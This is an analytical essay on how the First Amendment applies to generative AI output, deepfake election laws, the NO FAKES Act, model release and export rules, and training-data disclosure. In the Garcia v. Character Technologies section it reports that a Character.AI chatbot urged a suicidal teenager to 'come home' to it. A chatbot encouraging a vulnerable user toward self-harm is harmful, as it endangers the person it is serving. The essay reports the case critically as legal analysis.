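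Sunstein first asks what kind of restriction a law imposes. He imagines a law saying "No bot may speak ill of the president" and calls it abhorrent to conclude that the law is valid because bots lack rights. He would strike it down because it discriminates by viewpoint and affects human readers. He would also presume that a ban on chatbots discussing foreign policy is invalid, because it singles out a subject.

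But Sunstein counts both a pause and "a flat ban on certain kinds of AI" as content-neutral restrictions. Those face the easier test, intermediate scrutiny, under which a rule must also leave people ample other ways to communicate. He does not say that every such ban would pass, and he thinks a law allowing AI use only in petrol stations would fail. Still, his approach protects most strongly against rules about what AI may say, and less against taking the tool away, which was the measure Duffield mainly had in mind.

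### Intention and human contribution

Atkinson, who teaches at the University of Texas, and his co-authors, two AI researchers, go further than Salib and deny that the output is speech at all. In their view, speech requires a human who intends to convey something. If someone knocks over a can of paint and it lands on paper, a police officer may throw the paper away without raising a First Amendment question, but a painting made at an easel is protected. A model has no intentions, and its developers do not intend any particular answer. Because the output is not speech, they argue, listeners have no First Amendment right to hear it.

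Atkinson and colleagues support this by listing things they say generative AI cannot do, including making significant innovations. Later systems have made that claim outdated, but the legal argument doesn't depend on it, because a system could solve a hard problem without meaning to tell anyone anything.

The resident is a harder case for the theory. Barthold mentions Jackson Pollock, who did not know exactly where his paint would land but, unlike the person who knocked over the can, meant to make a painting. The resident likewise meant to make a picture of the governor. Atkinson and colleagues would protect what she does with the picture. They compare it to the black armband in *Tinker v. Des Moines* (1969), where the students' protest was speech although making the cloth was not. But they say nobody has a right to the most convenient tool, just as a sculptor who gets good results by firing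 a machine gun at marble has no right to the gun. They would apply a weak version of intermediate scrutiny when a restriction on output is likely to affect what people say later.

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kate Crawford looks to copyright law for a middle position. In 2025 a federal appeals court held that only a human can be an author under the Copyright Act, so a computer scientist could not register a picture he credited to his AI system alone. The Copyright Office asks how much a person contributed creatively to a work and how predictably the output followed from that contribution. Crawford would have courts ask the same questions before treating anyone as the speaker.

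A journalist who drafts an article and uses AI to tighten the prose would pass. An artist who works through hundreds of prompts would pass only for selecting and arranging the results. A campaign worker who tells a swarm of AI agents to produce and post thousands of messages would fail. To avoid discouraging ordinary users, Crawford would presume that someone is speaking once they show a meaningful contribution, for instance with drafts or chat logs. The resident could show her forty versions, but the neighbour would have only one line to show. Crawford would presume the opposite for material produced faster than anyone could oversee.

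Copyright is a doubtful model, though, because failing its test has such different consequences. Copyright law lets anyone copy a picture that has no human author, while Crawford's test could let the government ban a picture that has no human speaker. Facts show the difference, since nobody can copyright a bare fact, but the Supreme Court has said that facts are the starting point for much of the most important speech. Barthold also doubts that judges can measure human choice. He asks whether a newspaper editor who picked an opinion piece by tossing a coin would lose protection.

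Crawford also argues that the cases on listeners involved human speakers, and she cites a recent ruling that people had no right to listen to captive monkeys. She adds that in *Murthy v. Missouri* the Supreme Court rejected a general right to hear everything online. The lack of a human speaker is a more serious problem for the neighbour than *Murthy*, which should not matter much because she asked a particular question and wants the answer.

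Applied to the two examples, the theories leave Duffield with the following:

| | The resident's picture | The chatbot's answer | Duffield's tool argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volokh, Lemley and Henderson | Protected as her speech | Protected because of its reader | Stands in full |
| Barthold | Protected | Protected because of its reader and the company | Stands, though the reader's right does most of the work |
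| Sunstein | Protected as her speech | Protected because of its reader | Stands, but a flat ban may face the easier test |
| Salib | Her speech once she posts it | Weak right to read it | Survives with intermediate scrutiny |
| Knight First Amendment Institute essay | Her selection and arrangement count | Probably no speaker | Stands only where the user contributes enough |
| Atkinson and colleagues | Her use of it is speech | Not speech | Mostly fails |

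All of them protect the resident when she posts her picture. The neighbour needs a right to read, which the comparison with a pen does not establish. Duffield would have to add Barthold's argument or Sunstein's to defend the most common use of a chatbot.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

A federal court in Florida faced the question when a mother sued Character.AI over her teenage son's suicide. He had long conversations with a chatbot on its platform that imitated a queen from *Game of Thrones*. In the last one, before he killed himself, he suggested that he could "come home" to her, and the chatbot urged him to. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. Its lawyers argued that the public had a right to receive information, whether or not the chatbot or its maker had a right to speak.

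In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", and that the company had failed to explain why words strung together by a language model are speech. She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*, in which Barrett asked whether a human being makes an expressive choice when a platform uses an AI tool to determine which posts are "hateful" and remove them.

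Conway declined to decide at an early stage that the First Amendment covers chatbot output, which let the lawsuit continue, but she did not rule that such output is unprotected. Barthold complains that Barrett was only raising questions and that several judges have treated them as answers. The parties later settled, so the case never produced a final decision on whether the First Amendment covers the output. Even a ruling that the output was speech would not necessarily have defeated the mother's claim, because the law can sometimes impose liability for speech.

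The speakers at the September 2026 briefing were closer together than the academic debate might suggest. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) said that some of what developers do to create a chatbot is expressive and a lot of it is not, and that the difficulty is telling which is which. She also thought the largest First Amendment danger was probably officials trying to control which information and viewpoints people see. Barthold, who had moved to NetChoice, a technology trade association, said he had deliberately put the AI companies' rights third, after the rights to receive information and to use tools for speech. He counted even a chatbot's sense of humour as an expressive decision by its maker, so he would find far more expression in a company's design work than Iorio would.

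Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy audience that the speech interests belong particularly to users. She expected the harder arguments to be about who is liable when a chatbot's information leads to harm, since one company may build the model, another may offer it to the public and a third may supply the safety rules. She was also unsure how, if at all, the First Amendment applies when an AI agent buys someone the wrong airline ticket.

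## How the argument applies to rules on deepfakes, likenesses, model release and training

Duffield argued mainly against taking generators away from people. American legislators have mostly regulated the output rather than the generators, beginning with fake recordings of politicians. Texas and California passed the first laws on election deepfakes in 2019. At least 20 states had such laws by July 2025, according to the journalism professors Stewart and Littau in *The Right to Lie with AI?*

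### Election deepfakes

On deception, Duffield told Human Progress that most frauds rely on context, so he was "not quite as concerned about this as a lot of people are". His example was a 2022 video in which President Zelensky of Ukraine appeared to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. Duffield thought the Russian government had probably released it. Zelensky had appeared on the streets of Kyiv only days before, urging everyone to keep fighting, so nobody believed he had changed his mind. But context may not be the only reason the video failed. It was also crude, and Ukrainian officials had warned the public about two weeks earlier to expect one like it.

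Evidence from the 2024 elections mostly supports him. Calvet-Bademunt (2025), in *The AI Election Panic*, describes a review of all 78 cases in a *WIRED* collection by Princeton researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. Half of the AI content was not deceptive, and the deceptive content mostly reached people already inclined to believe it. Ordinary editing software remained cheap and similarly effective. But the collection can include only fakes that somebody noticed, and generators have improved a great deal since 2024. Calvet-Bademunt also cautions that the findings may not hold for local elections, where there are fewer reporters to expose a fake.

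Context can also help a liar. Before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, up to 20,000 voters received calls that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting. Recorded calls from politicians are common before an election, so the setting made the fake more believable.

A parody can lose its context when someone reposts it. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political satire as "Mr Reagan", used an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice to make her appear to call herself "the ultimate diversity hire" in a video he labelled a parody. Elon Musk reposted it without the label, and his post received more than 129 million views, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's article *Political Deepfakes and Elections*.

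### *Kohls v. Bonta* and the case for labels

Governor Gavin Newsom denounced the video, and in September 2024 he signed two California laws aimed at such material. AB 2839 applied to people who make or share deceptive election media, while AB 2655 required large platforms to block or label it. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute says in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) that it sued on Kohls's behalf within minutes of the signing.

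Judge John Mendez of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled against AB 2839 in August 2025. In his *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025), he accepted that deepfakes can influence voters and that California had a compelling reason to protect its elections. But the law covered fakes likely to harm a candidate and not fakes likely to help one, so it discriminated by viewpoint. It also let anyone who received a fake sue over it, even if it had fooled or hurt nobody.

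California replied that it had exempted satire. The exemption required a label at least as large as the biggest text in the video, which would often have filled the screen. Mendez wrote that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke". At the hearing, the state's lawyer took no position on whether the Harris video broke the law.

EPIC had defended AB 2839 in a brief by Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic, described in *Clinic Represents EPIC in Election Deepfake Case* (2025). EPIC compared the law with older ones against impersonating officials and misusing someone's likeness, but conceded that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly". Mendez suggested narrower rules against false statements about when, where or how to vote, or against falsehoods that actually interfere with voting. Such rules might cover the New Hampshire calls. His injunction protects only Kohls and the two other plaintiffs.

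Duffield has not commented publicly on Kohls's challenge to AB 2839. His argument about tools adds little to the case, because AB 2839 did not restrict generators and held users responsible, as he says the law should. Kohls won because the First Amendment protects much misleading political speech, whatever people use to produce it. Duffield took the same view of false claims about vaccines, so he would probably welcome the result.

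AB 2655 is closer to Duffield's usual subject because it put the burden on intermediaries. But Judge Mendez held that Section 230 overrode the entire law, as the Daily Journal reported in *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025). Mendez declined to rule on the free-speech arguments, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*.

In January 2026, California asked the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit to reinstate AB 2655. Kohls and others replied that the state had not proved such content "ever deceived a single voter", MediaPost reported in *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. That argument is risky because Mendez had found in his other ruling that ordinary people mistook some of the challengers' own videos for real. FIRE and TechFreedom supported the challengers in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). No decision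 on the appeal is known.

Stewart and Littau expect most deepfake bans to fail in court and label requirements to fare better. Some states ban deepfakes only shortly before an election, such as in the last 30 days in Texas, but in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) the Supreme Court struck down limits on political spending that applied during similar periods. In the same case, it upheld disclaimer requirements for political advertisements because they burden speech without suppressing it. Stewart and Littau add that an AI label describes the recording without naming an anonymous speaker, so it should deter few people.

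Courts have been less receptive so far. Mendez refused to treat the label on satire like a campaign-finance disclosure and applied strict scrutiny. Montana's law came closer to what Stewart and Littau recommend. It banned only undisclosed AI in political advertisements, Charles (2026) reports in *Judge Blocks Montana From Enforcing This Law Against AI Deepfakes*. Judge Susan Watters still ruled in September 2026 for a political action committee accused of breaking it, as Hansen reported in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*. The law's treatment of viewpoint was again the problem, because it made criticism part of the offence, Manney (2026) writes in *Montana Wanted to Stop AI Lies*.

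A law that required the same small label on flattering and hostile fakes would avoid that problem, though a court following Mendez would still apply strict scrutiny. The law also might not do much good, since Stewart and Littau concede that malicious people won't label their fakes. Someone could even publish a genuine video marked "manipulated" alongside an unmarked fake.

### Replicas of voices and faces

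The NO FAKES Act of 2026, a bill in the US Senate, covers much more than elections. It would give everyone a property right in realistic computer-generated replicas of their voice or appearance. Sharing such a replica would require permission from that person or, for up to 70 years after the person's death, from whoever then held the right. The bill would also make companies liable for tools "primarily designed" to produce unauthorised replicas. It would exempt fleeting uses, genuine news reports, and commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody that are "consistent with the public interest".

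A platform that received a complaint would have to remove the replica quickly and filter out other copies. A platform that failed to do so would owe $25,000 for each work if it had acted in good faith, and as much as $750,000 if it had not. The person who posted the replica could send a notarised objection, but the platform would not have to restore the post.

Senators including Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, sponsored earlier versions of the bill. They argued that performers and ordinary people need a way to stop others from using their voices and faces without consent, and cited a 2023 song that imitated Drake and the Weeknd. The Supreme Court gave this kind of right some support in *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard* (1977), when it held that the First Amendment did not protect a television station from a human cannonball's claim after the station broadcast his entire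 15-second act. A singer has a similar complaint if a record company copies her voice to avoid hiring her.

Duffield has not discussed the bill. Cato's case against it comes from David Inserra, who objects that the exceptions form a closed list and that phrases like "bona fide" leave room for arguments about a speaker's motives. When the Judiciary Committee considered the bill, Senator Peter Welch said it was needed to stop an AI advertisement attacking Representative Becca Balint, because the ad "was not satire". An attack on a member of Congress is political speech whether or not it is funny, so Welch's remark is good evidence for Inserra's worry.

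Inserra's strongest objection is that a platform loses little by taking down a lawful parody but could owe a great deal for leaving up an unlawful replica. The platform could not rely on Section 230, which does not cover intellectual property claims. Duffield described a similar imbalance in his work on jawboning.

The size of the risk is less certain. Inserra cites a trade association's estimate that a service could owe more than $1 billion for roughly 1,300 uploads, which assumes roughly the maximum liability for each. A service that acted in good faith would owe about $32.5 million for the same uploads. He also expects many improper complaints, because the bill borrows its procedure from copyright law. Studies of copyright complaints have put the improper share at 5 to 70 percent, so it is hard to predict from them how many complaints under the bill would be improper.

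Inserra overstates the rule on tools. He says the bill would outlaw building a tool "capable of" making an unauthorised replica, but the standard he quotes is "primarily designed", and an ordinary image generator has many other uses. The bill's wording is close to the Supreme Court's rule for video recorders, which Duffield offers as a model. The bill would clearly cover a program sold for cloning celebrities' voices. Inserra's example of an app that animates photographs without the permission of everyone in them is a harder case.

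The Judiciary Committee had approved the bill by early July 2026, leaving votes in the full Senate and the House still to come.

### Releasing models and exporting them

Duffield's argument applies most directly to rules on releasing models, because those rules can take the tool away. In September 2022, Representative Anna Eshoo wrote to the national security adviser and the White House science office about Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI had released the month before. People had used it to make pornography, some of it of real people, and pictures of beaten Asian women. She asked the officials to act against "unsafe" models that do not moderate what users make, and suggested export controls as one method.

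Duffield told Human Progress that Eshoo had called open-source models unsafe in her letter. That overstates what she wrote. She objected to the lack of moderation and said she favoured democratising access to AI. But his paraphrase is a fair description of what her standard would mean in practice. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its filters, and removing Stable Diffusion's was easy, so developers could satisfy a strict duty to moderate every output only by keeping their models on their own servers.

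He was also "very skeptical" of putting generators under military export controls as dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. He compared the idea to the government's treatment of files for 3D-printed guns. Export rules can also restrict publication at home, because a file posted online is available abroad. The Commerce Department's January 2025 rule was narrower than he feared. It would have restricted exports of the trained parameters, or weights, of the most powerful closed models, but it exempted published weights. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

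Courts faced a similar dispute over encryption software in the 1990s, when the government told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program. A Ninth Circuit panel sided with him in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another and officials had too much discretion over licences. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government then loosened its rules and the court never issued a new decision.

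*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is therefore the firmer precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. But because code also makes computers do things, the court called for intermediate scrutiny.

Weights are harder to fit into this reasoning. One programmer writes source code and another can read it, but a training process produces billions of weights that nobody wrote individually or can read like a program. Researchers do study weights to learn how a model behaves, but that alone doesn't make them speech, since people also learn from studying leaves, which aren't speech.

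Duffield can avoid this difficulty because he defends generators as a means of speaking, like paper and ink, which are not speech themselves. This defense works well for an image generator but less well for a model that can also break into computer networks, since the government could argue that it was restricting the hacking, not the expression. A court applying intermediate scrutiny might accept that argument.

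David Atkinson, who wrote a paper with two AI researchers denying that AI output is speech, also rejects the policy case for open models. In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (2025), he argues that publishing a model should not excuse its developer from rules that apply to everyone else. In his view, open models often make unlawful conduct easier and have not really weakened the largest companies, and developers use talk of democratisation to win exemptions. He would make a narrow exception for non-commercial research. But equal treatment does not settle the dispute over Eshoo's letter, because Duffield was objecting to a standard that only closed models could meet.

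### Training data

Duffield made no separate argument that training a model is speech. He explained that a generator learns associations from its training data, but he drew no constitutional conclusion from this.

To extend Duffield's argument to training, someone would have to show that a limit on training is a limit on expression. The best comparison is with other early steps in producing speech, such as recording a video, which courts have treated as part of the resulting speech. By the same reasoning, a ban on training chatbots would restrict what people could later write and read with them.

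The First Amendment does not fully protect those early steps, however. In *Project Veritas v. Schmidt* (2025), the full Ninth Circuit treated recording as protected speech but still upheld an Oregon law against secretly recording conversations. Anyone using the argument against a particular rule would also have to explain how that rule differs from the ordinary laws on copyright, privacy and electricity that bind other businesses. A developer who chose texts to give a model a particular outlook would have a better claim than one who copied everything available.

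A lawsuit over California's AB 2013 comes closest to testing the idea that training is speech. Since January 2026, the law has required developers of publicly available generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued in December 2025. According to Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, the company argues that the law takes its trade secrets and forces it to speak. But AB 2013 still lets xAI train on the same material, and the company is objecting to having to describe it, so xAI could win without any court deciding that training is speech.

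In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) excerpts his decision. Bernal treated the law as requiring companies to speak directly to the public, which normally calls for strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial, as PPC Land explains in *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*.

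Both sides have since filed their main arguments in the Ninth Circuit. xAI called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", Moreno (2026) reported in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California replied in July that information to help consumers choose between models is "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). No ruling on the appeal is known. According to an analysis on Lawfare, the court's choice of test is likely to affect other AI transparency laws.

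The Knight Institute, in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), supports California on the speech claim because disclosure helps people make informed decisions about AI systems. Listeners' interests are among the best grounds for protecting a chatbot's answers, but here they count against xAI. Duffield's concern for access to tools doesn't help the company either, since posting a summary takes nothing away from users. His argument would be stronger if California had forbidden training on particular material. A ban on using books critical of the state, for example, would limit what people could later learn from a chatbot, and a court would readily recognise it as viewpoint discrimination.
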